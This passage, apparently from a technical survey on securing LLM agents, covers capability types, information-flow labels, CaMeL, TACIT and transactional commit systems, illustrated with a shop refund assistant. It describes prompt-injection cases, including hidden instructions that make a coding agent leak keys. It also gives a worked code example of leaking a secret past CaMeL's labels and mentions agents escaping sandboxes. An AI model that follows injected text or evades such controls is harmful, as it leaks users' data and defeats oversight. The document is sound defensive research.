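A specification can also make it possible to prove facts about every agent of a certain form. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, does this with a lambda calculus, a minimal formal language in which programs consist of functions. Its building blocks include a model call, a tool call, memory, a choice between branches and a loop $\mathbf{fix}_n$ that runs at most $n$ rounds. Liu proves several theorems, of which these matter most here:

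- **Type safety:** a well-typed agent either produces a value of the expected type or stops at a failed check with a defined error.
- **Termination:** a loop with limit $n$ ends after at most $n$ rounds, provided that each model and tool call ends.
- **Cost:** a loop costs at most $n$ times the price of its most expensive call.

The cost theorem counts one call per round, but each round of the usual loop contains a model call and a tool call. The paper's table of predicted costs uses $2n$ calls, which is the safer figure.

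Liu checked the core theory with the proof assistant Coq, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The Coq code has 1,519 lines and 42 theorems, with no step left unproved. The proofs assume that every model and tool call returns a result, which real services don't always do. They also cover only deterministic models, which run at temperature zero (temperature controls how randomly the decoder picks tokens). A model at 0.3 still picks tokens at random, though Liu argues that the proofs cover most practical cases because 72 per cent of the configurations that set a temperature use 0.3 or less. The paper's own introductory example uses 0.7.

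These theorems guarantee rather little about side effects. Model inputs and outputs are all strings, so a pipeline's types needn't distinguish an order number from the text of an email. A pipeline can also terminate with its work unfinished, since a loop can reach its limit after the refund and before the ledger entry. The paper's overview describes a loop with no rounds left as stuck, but its formal rules return the last input unchanged. Under the formal rules, the shop would get an ordinary-looking result instead of an error that somebody investigates. Liu sketches an extension whose types would list the effects an agent may have, so that a compiler could check a live or test handler against them, but leaves its development to later work.

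Liu also used the calculus to examine 835 agent configurations from GitHub, which are files that list an agent's model, prompt, tools and limits. Of these, 786 (94.1 per cent) lacked something necessary, most often a tool for ending the loop. Liu stresses that this doesn't show that the agents fail when they run, because the missing parts may be in the accompanying Python code. In a sample of 50 reported errors, 27 were genuine and 23 concerned parts that the code or the environment supplied. When the analysis also covered the Python code, 96 per cent of the errors it still reported in this sample were genuine. A reviewer therefore often can't judge an agent from its configuration file alone.

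### Writing contracts or learning them

The refund assistant needs four contracts, which a developer could write in a day or two. A company with hundreds of changing tools may not be able to keep up by hand and may be tempted to have a model write the contracts. *Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) infers them from each tool's documentation and from traces of its use. Each contract is a simple list of the facts a tool requires, the facts it produces, a risk label and an optional cost. A filter then shows the agent only the tool it needs for its next step.

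In the test, 102 tasks drew on 100 synthetic tools. Agents completed 98 per cent of the tasks with learned contracts, 99 per cent with handwritten ones and 77.5 per cent when they could choose from all 100 tools. The filter also cut the average number of tokens per task from 26,172 to about 2,500. Traces were important because documentation often left out what the next step needed. For example, models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the tool for changing an event requires one event's identifier. The filter showed the right tool in 84 per cent of steps when contracts came from documentation alone, and in every step when they also drew on traces.

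These results are about choosing the right tool, which is easier than preventing a wrong effect. The tools only simulated their actions, and the traces came mostly from successful runs. The contracts used a fixed vocabulary of facts, so they could state that a refund requires an order, but not that the total must stay below the price. Models that had only names, schemas or documentation got about a third of their risk labels wrong on average. Successful traces also don't show what a tool does when its precondition fails. No number of traces can prove a frame condition, since the next call may change something that no earlier call did.

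A model could also translate the shop's written policy into contracts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), calls specification the bottleneck for safe agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of models' translations into PDDL, a language that describes actions by their preconditions and effects, had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues are more optimistic and report that frontier models can translate policies into Agent-C's language. The evidence on this question is thin, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

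Learned contracts seem good enough for read-only tools, where a mistake means a retry. For refunds and emails, a person should write the contract or at least review it line by line. Suresh Babu and Iyer likewise want people to be able to review contracts for tools that send, delete or share. Much of the work is deciding what the shop wants, such as which card should receive a refund. Traces can't show that, because they record what the shop has done, including its mistakes.

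## Limiting what the model's code may touch

The contract for issue_refund includes a check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. The shop could make this check unnecessary by giving the model's code no way to refund any other order. Such limits are most useful when the model writes whole programs, because a program can combine permitted operations in ways nobody planned for.

### Capabilities, allowlists and confirmation prompts

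A capability is an unforgeable value that a program must hold to use a given resource. Suppose the scaffold looks up the customer's order and passes the model's program an object called `refund4417`, whose only method pays up to 40 euros for that order. A program that holds only this object can't refund order 4471, because it has no function that turns an order number into a payment. The principle of least authority is to give each component only the capabilities its task requires. The PocketOS token violated this principle because it could delete volumes as well as manage domains.

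An allowlist lets the program request anything and filters the requests by name, such as a file path or a shell command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, describes a coding agent that required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers. Its developers had exempted a common network command that looked harmless, so instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use it to leak secret keys. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read as data.

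Confirmation prompts leave the decision to a person, but Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that people tire of frequent prompts and start to ignore them. Prompts and allowlists also apply to one action at a time, so neither reliably stops an agent from reading a secret file in one permitted step and sending it out in another. Ordinary capabilities don't prevent this either when a program holds one for the file and one for the network.

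### How TACIT checks a program

Odersky (the designer of the Scala programming language) and his colleagues built TACIT to close this gap. It is an MCP server that accepts programs instead of individual tool calls. The agent sends Scala 3 code, which the server runs only if it passes the compiler's checks.

The check uses capture checking, an experimental Scala feature that records in a value's type which capabilities the value can access. For example, `String ->{f} Unit` is the type of a function that takes text, returns no result and may use the file `f`. A function of type `String -> Unit` is pure, meaning it can't use any capability, so it can't write to a file or contact a server.

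In this sketch, the refund assistant works with a customer's card number:

```scala
val card = readClassified("customers/4417/card.txt")
val ending = card.map(c => c.takeRight(4))  // accepted
card.map(c => println(c))                   // rejected
```

The first line returns the number inside a wrapper of type `Classified[String]`. The agent's code can't take the number out and can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method or a similar one, which applies the function to the content and wraps the result again. `map` accepts only pure functions. Taking the last four digits needs no capability, so the compiler accepts the second line. Printing needs an output capability, so the function in the third line has a type like `String ->{io} Unit`. That doesn't match the required pure type, so the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs.

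If the agent prints `ending` outside `map`, it receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user's own terminal shows the digits. The code can also pass wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, such as one running locally, and the answer comes back wrapped. An untrusted cloud model can thus have a confidential complaint summarized without reading it.

Capture checking also limits how long a capability lasts. A program gets access to files only inside a block:

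```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("orders") {
  () => access("orders/4417.txt").read()
}
```

This block returns a function that would read the file after the block ends. The compiler rejects this code because the function's type refers to the file capability, which exists only inside the block.

TACIT compiles all of the agent's code in safe mode, which bans the Scala features that could prevent the compiler from tracking a capability, such as unchecked type casts and reflection (code that inspects and calls other code at run time). Library authors can exempt a module that uses these features internally, but they must then ensure its safety themselves. Safe mode permits exceptions, which could carry a secret in an error message, so TACIT catches them at run time and turns them into ordinary values that it can wrap.

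The trusted base consists of the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime and, if the user has set one up, the trusted model. Computer-checked proofs cover the core of the type system, but Odersky and colleagues have not yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides the promised protection. The library also checks file paths, web hosts and shell commands at run time against the lists for which the program requested access. Once an external command has started, only a sandbox can restrict it, because the types no longer apply. A program could also leak a little information through its running time.

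### Tests of TACIT

To test for leaks, Odersky and colleagues set up a software project with a directory of API keys, a database and classified documents. They combined each of 12 ordinary tasks, such as listing the functions described in a README file, with 10 prompt injections. In another 11 prompts, the user asked for secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them. The table shows how many runs leaked a secret.

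| Model | Prompts | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ordinary task with injection | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious user | 2 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Ordinary task with injection | 3 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious user | 8 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

The zeros in the last column are what a correct implementation of the type system should produce, so the test mainly confirms that the implementation works. The wrapper didn't prevent useful work, since Sonnet completed 99.2 per cent of the ordinary tasks with it and MiniMax 90.0 per cent, compared with 83.3 and 88.3 per cent without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's 83.3 per cent is partly an artefact, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

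Writing Scala didn't seem to handicap the models. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models solved between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points more tasks than with ordinary tool calls. Fewer than 8 per cent of the programs in these tests needed another attempt after a compiler error. On the 300 software bugs of SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax's score dropped from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent. These results are weaker evidence of how well the models work under tight restrictions because, judging by the published function signatures, the airline agent could cancel any reservation whose number it knew.

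### Authority that outlasts its purpose

A file capability in TACIT ends with its block of code, but a coding agent's subtask can take many separate model calls. Santos-Grueiro calls access that remains after its subtask has ended "lingering authority" and built a monitor, PORTICO, to remove it. In his running example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file of a program and briefly needs a second file:

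1. At the start, the agent can use only the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. The agent requests access to the second file. The task's contract lists this file as available on request, so PORTICO creates handles for reading and writing it. A handle is an opaque identifier that PORTICO checks against its own record of current grants.
3. The agent edits the file through the handles.
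4. The tests pass, and PORTICO revokes the grant. The handles disappear from the agent's options, and PORTICO rejects any later attempt to use them.

The agent may still have the file's name, but the name gives it no access. The event that ends a grant must come from trusted software, such as the test runner, or from an authenticated person. If the model writes that the subtask is complete, PORTICO ignores the statement.

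Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. With Qwen3-Coder 30B, both completed all ten runs. PORTICO then denied all ten attempts to read a file after its grant had ended, while the other version allowed all ten. In six more cases involving file changes, git commands and network requests, PORTICO blocked every late action and the other version blocked none. This outcome was almost certain in advance because revocation was the only difference. The comparison doesn't show how often agents misuse leftover access in practice.

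Agents completed fewer runs when their access was tighter. On 37 coding tasks with five runs each, they finished 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed allowlist, though about 8 per cent of the allowlist runs went beyond what the task permitted. When agents couldn't request further access, only 21 per cent of runs succeeded. In another test on real Python projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with revocation and all 42 without it. Some contracts ended access too early or offered no trusted way to restore it. The refund assistant would have the same problem if closing a complaint ended its access to the order and the customer wrote back the next day.

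### Labels on data

Information-flow control restricts where data can go after a program has read it. Every value carries a label, and the system checks the label before the value leaves the program. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls a tool a source if its results may contain text from an attacker.

A simple scheme uses the marks $S$ for secret and $U$ for untrusted. If a program computes $z$ from the values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the label of $z$ is

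$$\ell(z) = \ell(x_1) \cup \dots \cup \ell(x_n) \cup pc.$$

The term $pc$ contains the labels of all conditions that determined whether this line of the program would run. Without $pc$, a program could leak a secret even if it never copied it, for example by sending an email only if a balance is high. A sink is a place where values leave the program, such as an argument of issue_refund. The system permits the call only if $\ell(z)$ contains no mark that the sink forbids.

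Suppose a refund amount may come from secret data but not from untrusted data. The customer demands 400 euros in a message, and the lamp's price in the database is 40 euros.

| Proposed amount | Where it comes from | Label | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | The price in the database | $\{S\}$ | Yes |
| 400 | The customer's message | $\{U\}$ | No |
| 40 | The smaller of the price and the demand | $\{S, U\}$ | No |

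The last amount is correct, but the check blocks it because the message had a part in the calculation.

Any input can influence a language model's output, so the safe rule is to give the output the labels of all the inputs. *SPA* (2026) does this even for a model that can't call tools, because otherwise the model could repeat an attacker's text and have it labeled as trusted. It also treats the user's screen as a sink and checks each item before displaying it.

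### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines labels with a strict division of work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. A planning model reads only the user's trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which can return the value but can't call tools. The interpreter records each value's sources and permitted readers, and policy functions check these records before every tool call.

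Suppose a shop employee asks CaMeL to process the complaints in the inbox, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. The planning model has never read the complaint, so its program doesn't include a step that sends the list. The complaint can still make the quarantined model return order number 4471 instead of 4417, and only a policy on the refund call can block the resulting refund. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds that the plan is safe only if the quarantined model's answers don't control it. If the program issues a refund whenever the quarantined model reports a broken item, the customer controls whether that step runs through what they write in the complaint.

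AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks while exposed to prompt injections meant to divert them. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on it and quote CaMeL's original results. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort.

| Tasks | CaMeL | TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5 | 59.0 |
| Office work | 81.4 | 52.9 |
| Slack messages | 68.6 | 47.6 |
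| Travel booking | 74.3 | 68.6 |

One of 963 attacks succeeded against each system. TACIT's failure was a technicality, since the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker recommended another. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' utility comparable. That seems generous for office work and Slack, although the gaps there were below nine points with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AgentDojo version of TACIT appears to relax the rule on pure functions, since its instructions to the model mention side effects inside functions passed to `map`, and the payment function's signature includes no capability. The protection in this test therefore seems to come mainly from keeping untrusted text away from the agent, as in CaMeL.

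*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, calls CaMeL's loss of utility comparatively modest. This description may apply only to the division between the models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's utility on the banking tasks. Odersky and colleagues don't state whether the results they quote include these checks.

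Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. One of them works roughly like this:

```python
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(stranger, "rich")
```

If the balance is high, the third line sets `tmp` to false and CaMeL labels it secret. The condition in the fourth line then fails, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label. The check permits the email, and the stranger learns that the balance is high. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. CaMeL misses this leak because it labels only the assignments that run, and the leak comes from the skipped assignment to `rich`. CaMeL also retries failed programs in an ordinary loop that the labels don't cover. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit, so repeated attempts can reveal a whole secret.

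Garby and colleagues' alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They proved noninterference for all its programs, including agents that generate and run code. This means that if two runs differ only in their secret inputs, every public output has the same probability in both. The proof doesn't rule out leaks through whether a run finishes. A similar guarantee prevents untrusted inputs from changing trusted outputs. They checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean, and the interpreter they verified is the same program that calls the model. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL does without its policy checks, and it resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. CaMeLoT improves on CaMeL in another way, by checking the plan, including the order of its calls, before it runs.

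### When labels spread

Labels accumulate as a program runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a basic planner that combines the labels of everything in the conversation. Once the model has read one complaint, all its later tool arguments count as untrusted. The paper calls this sound but possibly too conservative, and mentions a remedy by Siddiqui and colleagues, which regenerates an answer from only the messages that influenced it. According to Garby and colleagues, the paper's full system, FIDES, uses the same division between two models as CaMeL. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated systems of different sizes and structures and found that good design reduced the loss of utility but couldn't fully prevent it.

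The refund assistant has this problem. The only reason to refund the lamp is the customer's claim that it arrived broken, so the decision to refund is also untrusted. A strict rule against untrusted influence on issue_refund would block every refund. The shop needs what Garby and colleagues call endorsement, a step that removes the untrusted label under a stated condition. For example, the scaffold could endorse the order number after confirming that it belongs to the customer, and endorse the decision to refund after an employee has looked at a photograph.

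Each endorsement is a deliberate exception to the guarantee. In LLMbda, endorsements appear explicitly in the program, where a reviewer can find them. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing an untrusted value doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

### Approving one exact action

An endorsement can be too broad if it makes a value trusted everywhere. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that limits each endorsement to a single field of a single action. The order number from the customer's message may fill the order field after validation, but the word "approved" in the same message can't fill an approval field. For patches, database commands and other content that causes changes, trusted code must also authorize the exact effect. The call itself needs permission too, so a message can't trigger a second refund by asking for a retry.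 All these permissions refer to one record of the action, and any change to the action after approval invalidates them.

In one test, agents completed 231 of 400 tasks on code repositories, and no unauthorized action ran. Of the other runs, 73 produced output the software couldn't parse, 61 lacked authorization for their effect, and 35 took authorized actions that didn't solve the task. In a separate set of 192 constructed cases, a check that only required calls to follow a schema let unauthorized values through every time.

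### Who writes the restrictions

The developer of a phone app can usually list its permissions once, because the app has a fixed purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that agents are harder to restrict because every request can bring a new task and the user describes it in ordinary language.

TACIT's reusable library has about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each set of customer-service tools needed a few hundred more, about as many as the JSON schemas they replaced. Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 fields to audit his gate's policies for 24 kinds of action. The first version had 18 gaps, including approvals in free text and content with effects that the policy had not marked. He didn't measure how long it takes to write contracts for PORTICO. If a contract offers the wrong file, PORTICO grants access to it.

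This work is manageable for the refund assistant, which has four tools, but it doesn't ensure that the assistant chooses the right permitted action. If the customer reports only a scratched lampshade, `refund4417` still lets the program pay the full 40 euros. The scaffold could lower the limit to 20 euros, but somebody would first have to decide how much to refund for a scratched lampshade.

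## Isolating, committing and undoing actions

The shop doesn't have to answer every such question in advance, because the scaffold can hold back the effects while the assistant works through a complaint. Code or an employee can then check the result before any money moves. The commit is the moment when a change becomes durable or visible outside the pipeline. The scaffold can easily discard the work before the commit, but afterwards somebody has to undo it, which is harder and sometimes impossible.

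How to hold an effect back depends on its class:

| Class | Tool | While the task runs | If the task passes the check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | get_order | Runs at once | Nothing to do | Nothing to do |
| Reversible | edit_ledger | Changes a copy of the row | The copy replaces the row | The scaffold discards the copy |
| Compensable | issue_refund | Waits in a queue, or runs at once if later steps need its result | The scaffold sends it, or accepts it as final | The scaffold deletes it, or runs the compensation |
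| Irreversible | send_email | Waits in a queue | The scaffold sends it last | The scaffold deletes it |

The check covers the whole task because calls that look fine separately may contradict each other. For example, one call may refund 40 euros while another sends an email that promises 400.

While the refund waits, the model receives a message that the refund is queued. This is enough for the refund assistant, which can write the email without the payment's reference number. But a travel agent may need a real flight confirmation before it can choose a hotel. In that case, the flight booking has to run immediately, and the scaffold needs a way to cancel it.

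At commit, the scaffold should send the refund first, so that it can still discard the ledger entry and the email if the payment service declines the refund. The scaffold can't guarantee that all three actions succeed or fail together, because the payment service and the mail server aren't part of the shop's transaction.

### Sandboxes and snapshots

A sandbox runs a program with limited access to files, the network and other programs. This isolation can fail, and agents got past it in several laboratory tests in 2026. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for undoing agents' actions, points out that users often want the agent to change their real files, and that isolation doesn't ensure the result is what they wanted. A person or program therefore still has to decide which changes leave the sandbox.

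Copying a large database for every task would be slow, so many systems use copy-on-write snapshots. At first, the snapshot and the original share all their data. When the program changes a block of data, the system copies that block and changes only the copy. Creating a snapshot therefore takes almost no time, and it needs extra storage only for the blocks that change. To discard the task's changes, the system deletes the copied blocks.

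*Safe to Resume?* (2026) mentions three snapshot systems for agents. CRAB chooses how much to save based on effects visible to the operating system. DeltaBox saves and restores files and running processes with little delay. AgentRewind saves the agent's conversation together with its environment so that the two still match after a restore. If a system restored only the files, the conversation would still record edits that no longer exist, and the model might build on them.

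Companies also sell snapshots for undoing agents' mistakes. IT Brew reports that Rubrik's "rewind" feature, released in August 2025, can roll back an agent's changes to files, databases and code. But restoring a whole live database would also erase whatever other people had changed since the snapshot, a problem that a private copy for each task avoids.

### The queue and approval at commit

*Cordon* calls its queue an effect outbox. Each entry records the recipient, the content, the earlier results the content came from, the status of any approval, an idempotency key (an identifier that stays the same if the system resends the action) and whether the action has been sent. Simpler queues can also help. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent files job records and could overwrite a good one. A consultant added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary buffer and notifies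 an employee, who can undo a mistake.

Asking for approval at commit, rather than before each call, lets the employee compare the complaint, the lamp's price, the refund, the ledger entry and the email in one place and decide once. In Cordon, an approval applies to one action in one transaction, with one recipient and a limited time window. Patil and colleagues suggest that outside services offer a "dry run" that shows what an action would change.

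An approval must also work only once. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested what happens when several processes resume the same paused run at the same moment, for example when two servers receive one employee's click. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action. If that action were a refund, ten processes would have paid it ten times. Khan's fix marks the approval as used in a shared database before anything runs. With this fix, only one process carried out the action in each of ten repetitions. Khan had not released the code when the paper appeared.

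### Cordon's transactions

Cordon gathers everything about a task into one record, which it calls a semantic transaction:

$$T = \langle scope, intents, R, W, D, E, O, G, A, status \rangle$$

For the broken lamp, the fields would contain roughly the following.

| Field | Meaning | Lamp refund |
|---|---|---|
| $scope$ | The task that gets a single decision | The complaint about order 4417 |
| $intents$ | The operations the model has requested | Look up, refund, edit, send |
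| $R$ | What the agent has read | The complaint and the order |
| $W$, $D$ | Local writes and deletions that Cordon can roll back | The new ledger total; no deletions |
| $E$ | External effects in the outbox | The refund and the email |
| $O$ | Results, and anything the agent derived from them | The price, a summary of the order, the draft email |
| $G$ | The lineage graph | Which of these items influenced which |
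| $A$ | The agent's authority and any approvals it still needs | Refunds of up to 40 euros on order 4417 |
| $status$ | The stage of the transaction | Active |

Cordon's prototype stages changes to files, so the shop would have to build the equivalent for database rows.

The lineage graph has an arrow from one item to another if the first influenced the second. Suppose the order record contains an internal note that the shop suspects the customer of fraud. The model summarizes the record and uses the summary in the email, which produces the path

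$$o_{order} \to o_{summary} \to e_{email}.$$

Cordon can block the email even if it paraphrases the note, because a path in the graph leads from confidential data to a recipient without permission to receive it. A filter that searches outgoing emails for the note's exact words would miss a paraphrase. The graph resembles the labels used in information-flow control, but Cordon applies it to the whole task at commit and doesn't claim to prove that nothing leaks.

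Whether a transaction may commit depends on the constraints at time $t$, written $C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t)$: what the user currently wants, what the agent may do, and the system's policy. The commit rule is

$$commit(T) \Rightarrow valid(T, C_t) \land staged(E) \land recoverable(W, D).$$

A transaction can commit only if it satisfies the current constraints, its external effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still roll back its local changes. The constraints are timestamped, so if an employee lowers the refund limit to 20 euros during the task, the new limit applies even to a refund already in the queue.

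The notation is less exact than it looks. *Cordon* presents the transaction as "a task-scoped runtime commit boundary rather than a formal semantic execution model". It defines $valid$ by nine conditions stated in words, one of which is that untrusted inputs don't "justify" sensitive local changes. Two programmers could implement that condition differently and both claim to follow it. The tuple is a good list of what a scaffold should record, but it can't be used to prove anything about the refund assistant.

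### The recovery log

A crash during the commit could leave the refund paid and the ledger unchanged. Before committing, Cordon therefore writes a manifest to disk that lists the staged changes and pending effects. After a restart, it uses the log to decide what to do:

| State at the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no sign that anything ran | Aborts the transaction |
| Partway through running a command | Leaves it for a person to review |
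| During the check | Repeats the check |
| After the check, before the commit finished | Finishes if the staged files still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
| An external effect has already gone out | Doesn't send it again without evidence that the first attempt never completed |

The last row is deliberately cautious. If the crash came just after Cordon sent the refund, an employee may have to check whether the customer received it. This caution seems right for payments, although a shop with frequent crashes would need the payment service's help to avoid a backlog of these checks.

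### Tests of Cordon

The main test used 45 workflows that ended in a harmful effect when nothing intervened. In one, a routine-looking helper command secretly changed a file that controls remote logins. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted far more files than the policy allowed. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. Adapted versions of existing defences, such as prompt guards, sandbox policies and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the damage was done.

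Cordon's developers wrote the adapted defences and also built the workflows, combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk that a check on a single call tends to miss. The result is good evidence that checks on single calls miss dangerous combinations, but weak evidence of how Cordon would perform against an attacker who had studied it. On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, agents solved about as many tasks with Cordon as without it.

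A separate test measured how well Cordon cleaned up after five scripted mistakes, with three trials of each. The table compares Cordon with Git commands that programmers often use for this.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median leftover file differences | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
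| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restore and reset left behind new, untracked files, and even the most thorough Git method failed to restore some file permissions. Cordon's rollback is fast because Cordon does most of the work before the rollback starts. But the median total time, including the failed step and the attempt to continue, was 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 to 111 with Git.

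Excluding the wait for approval, the 45 workflows ran 25 to 28 per cent faster on average with protection than without it. When every request was approved and the wait was included, they ran 22.7 per cent slower than without protection, averaging 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. These figures imply that each approval took only 12 or 13 seconds, and an employee who has to study a photograph of a lamp would take longer. *Cordon* attributes the time savings to stopping long unsafe runs early, so a shop whose complaints are mostly harmless shouldn't expect them.

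### Atomix

One task can also make another go wrong. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that share data, plans that run in parallel until the system chooses one, and tool calls that fail halfway.

Atomix gives every transaction an epoch, which is a number that records its place in the order. It also keeps a frontier for every resource, such as a ledger row. The frontier is at $e$ once every transaction with an epoch below $e$ that touches the resource has finished. When an agent has made all its calls, the scaffold seals the transaction, after which it can't add further reads or effects. If $\mathcal{R}(T)$ is the set of resources that transaction $T$ has read or may change, and $e(T)$ is its epoch, $T$ can commit only when

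$$frontier(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}(T).$$

This prevents the lost ledger update, in which two simultaneous refunds of 40 and 25 euros raised a total of 100 to 125 instead of 165. Suppose Atomix holds back ledger writes until commit:

| Step | Refund of 40 (epoch 7) | Refund of 25 (epoch 8) | Frontier | Ledger total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 100, prepares 140 | | 7 | 100 |
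| 2 | | Reads 100, prepares 125, has to wait | 7 | 100 |
| 3 | Commits | | 8 | 140 |
| 4 | | Aborts because the total it read is out of date | 8 | 140 |
| 5 | | Tries again as epoch 9: reads 140, prepares 165 | 9 | 140 |
| 6 | | Commits | 9 | 165 |

Refunds that touch different rows don't have to wait for each other. Manual edits bypass the frontier, so the database must still do its own comparison with the old value.

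Atomix buffers local changes where it can and applies them at commit. It runs reversible external actions immediately and, if the transaction aborts, compensates for them in reverse dependency order. It holds irreversible actions, such as emails, until commit. The shop could run issue_refund immediately and charge the customer again if the transaction aborts, but delaying the refund is safer because the assistant doesn't need its result to continue.

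If Atomix has to send several irreversible actions and a later one keeps failing, it can't undo those already sent, so it reports the unfinished transaction to an operator. Mohammadi and colleagues state that no layer above the tools can make such actions atomic across different services.

A test of Atomix's recovery made 30 per cent of tool calls fail in simulated shop customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Some calls failed before the action took place, and others after it but before the agent received the result. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leftover or duplicate effects. Replaying from a checkpoint did about as well, completing 16 of 30, but most other alternatives completed at most 7 per cent. In a separate email test, Atomix sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones.

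An earlier version of the paper shows the weakness of checkpoint replay, which sent 1,351 emails in runs that should have sent 1,200 in total. Frontiers matter when agents work at the same time, but the same version suggests that they contribute little to recovery from faults, since retrying without them worked about as well on simulated tasks (93 against 90 per cent).

The guarantees depend on adapters, small pieces of code that describe each tool's effects to Atomix. If an adapter for edit_ledger lists the whole ledger instead of one row, refunds wait unnecessarily. If it omits a row that the tool changes, Atomix allows conflicting writes. The code that advances the frontiers must also be correct for the guarantees to hold. The prototype runs in a single process and doesn't guarantee that an action happens exactly once after a crash.

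### What the two systems protect against

| | Cordon | Atomix |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Steps that are harmful in combination | Faults, simultaneous tasks and abandoned plans |
| Usual unit | A whole task | One phase of work, such as read, plan and write |
| External actions before commit | None | Reversible ones |
| Check of the content | Rules on data flow, authority and deletions | Only if the developer adds one |
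| Order between tasks | Locks during the commit | Epochs and frontiers |

For the refund assistant, Cordon could stop an email that reveals the fraud note, and Atomix could prevent the lost ledger update. A shop could combine them by running Cordon's rules in the check that Atomix lets developers insert before commit. Neither would block a 40-euro refund that is too high for a scratched lampshade unless the shop's policy covers the case or an employee objects at approval.

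### Retrying after a timeout

A transaction can still fail when the scaffold sends the refund. Suppose the shop makes 10,000 refunds and 2 per cent of the requests time out. The scaffold receives the same timeout in all 200 cases, but in half of them the payment service made the payment and only its reply was lost, while in the rest it never made the payment.

| Rule after a timeout | Payments made | Customers paid twice | Customers not paid |
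|---|---|---|---|
| Never retry | 9,900 | 0 | 100 |
| Retry as a new refund | 10,100 | 100 | 0 |
| Retry with the same idempotency key | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

At 40 euros per duplicate, the blind retries would cost the shop 4,000 euros. The table's figures are for the case where no other check stops the duplicates and every retry succeeds. If retries also timed out at the same rate and the scaffold kept retrying, there would be about 102 duplicates.

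The key is the identifier $k$ from the contract for issue_refund. The scaffold saves it before sending anything, and the payment service stores it with the result of the payment. When a retry arrives, the service pays only if it has not stored the key. Otherwise, it returns the first result.

The key only helps if the payment service checks it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the service must provide. It must detect and suppress duplicates in one atomic operation. Otherwise, if it crashed after paying but before storing the key, the retry would pay again, and if it crashed after storing the key but before paying, the retry would report success even though no payment was made. The service must also keep keys long enough to recognize late retries. If it deletes them after a day and the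 shop's scaffold is down for a weekend, the service will treat Monday's retry as a new refund.

Without a valid key, the scaffold can check whether the refund exists in the service. Even if the check finds no refund, the first request could still be in transit and go through a few seconds later. Issuing a new refund is safe only if the service also guarantees a time after which an old request can no longer take effect.

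Zhu and colleagues compared ways of deciding whether to wait, ask, retry or hand over to a person. In 37 simulated cases, a planner that searched several steps ahead completed 28, and so did three simpler programs. In another test, two language models completed 30 of 58 cases with the planner's advice and 9 of 58 with only the evidence. For handling timeouts, a few fixed rules in ordinary code therefore seem better than the model's judgment.

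### Why a restored agent may pay twice

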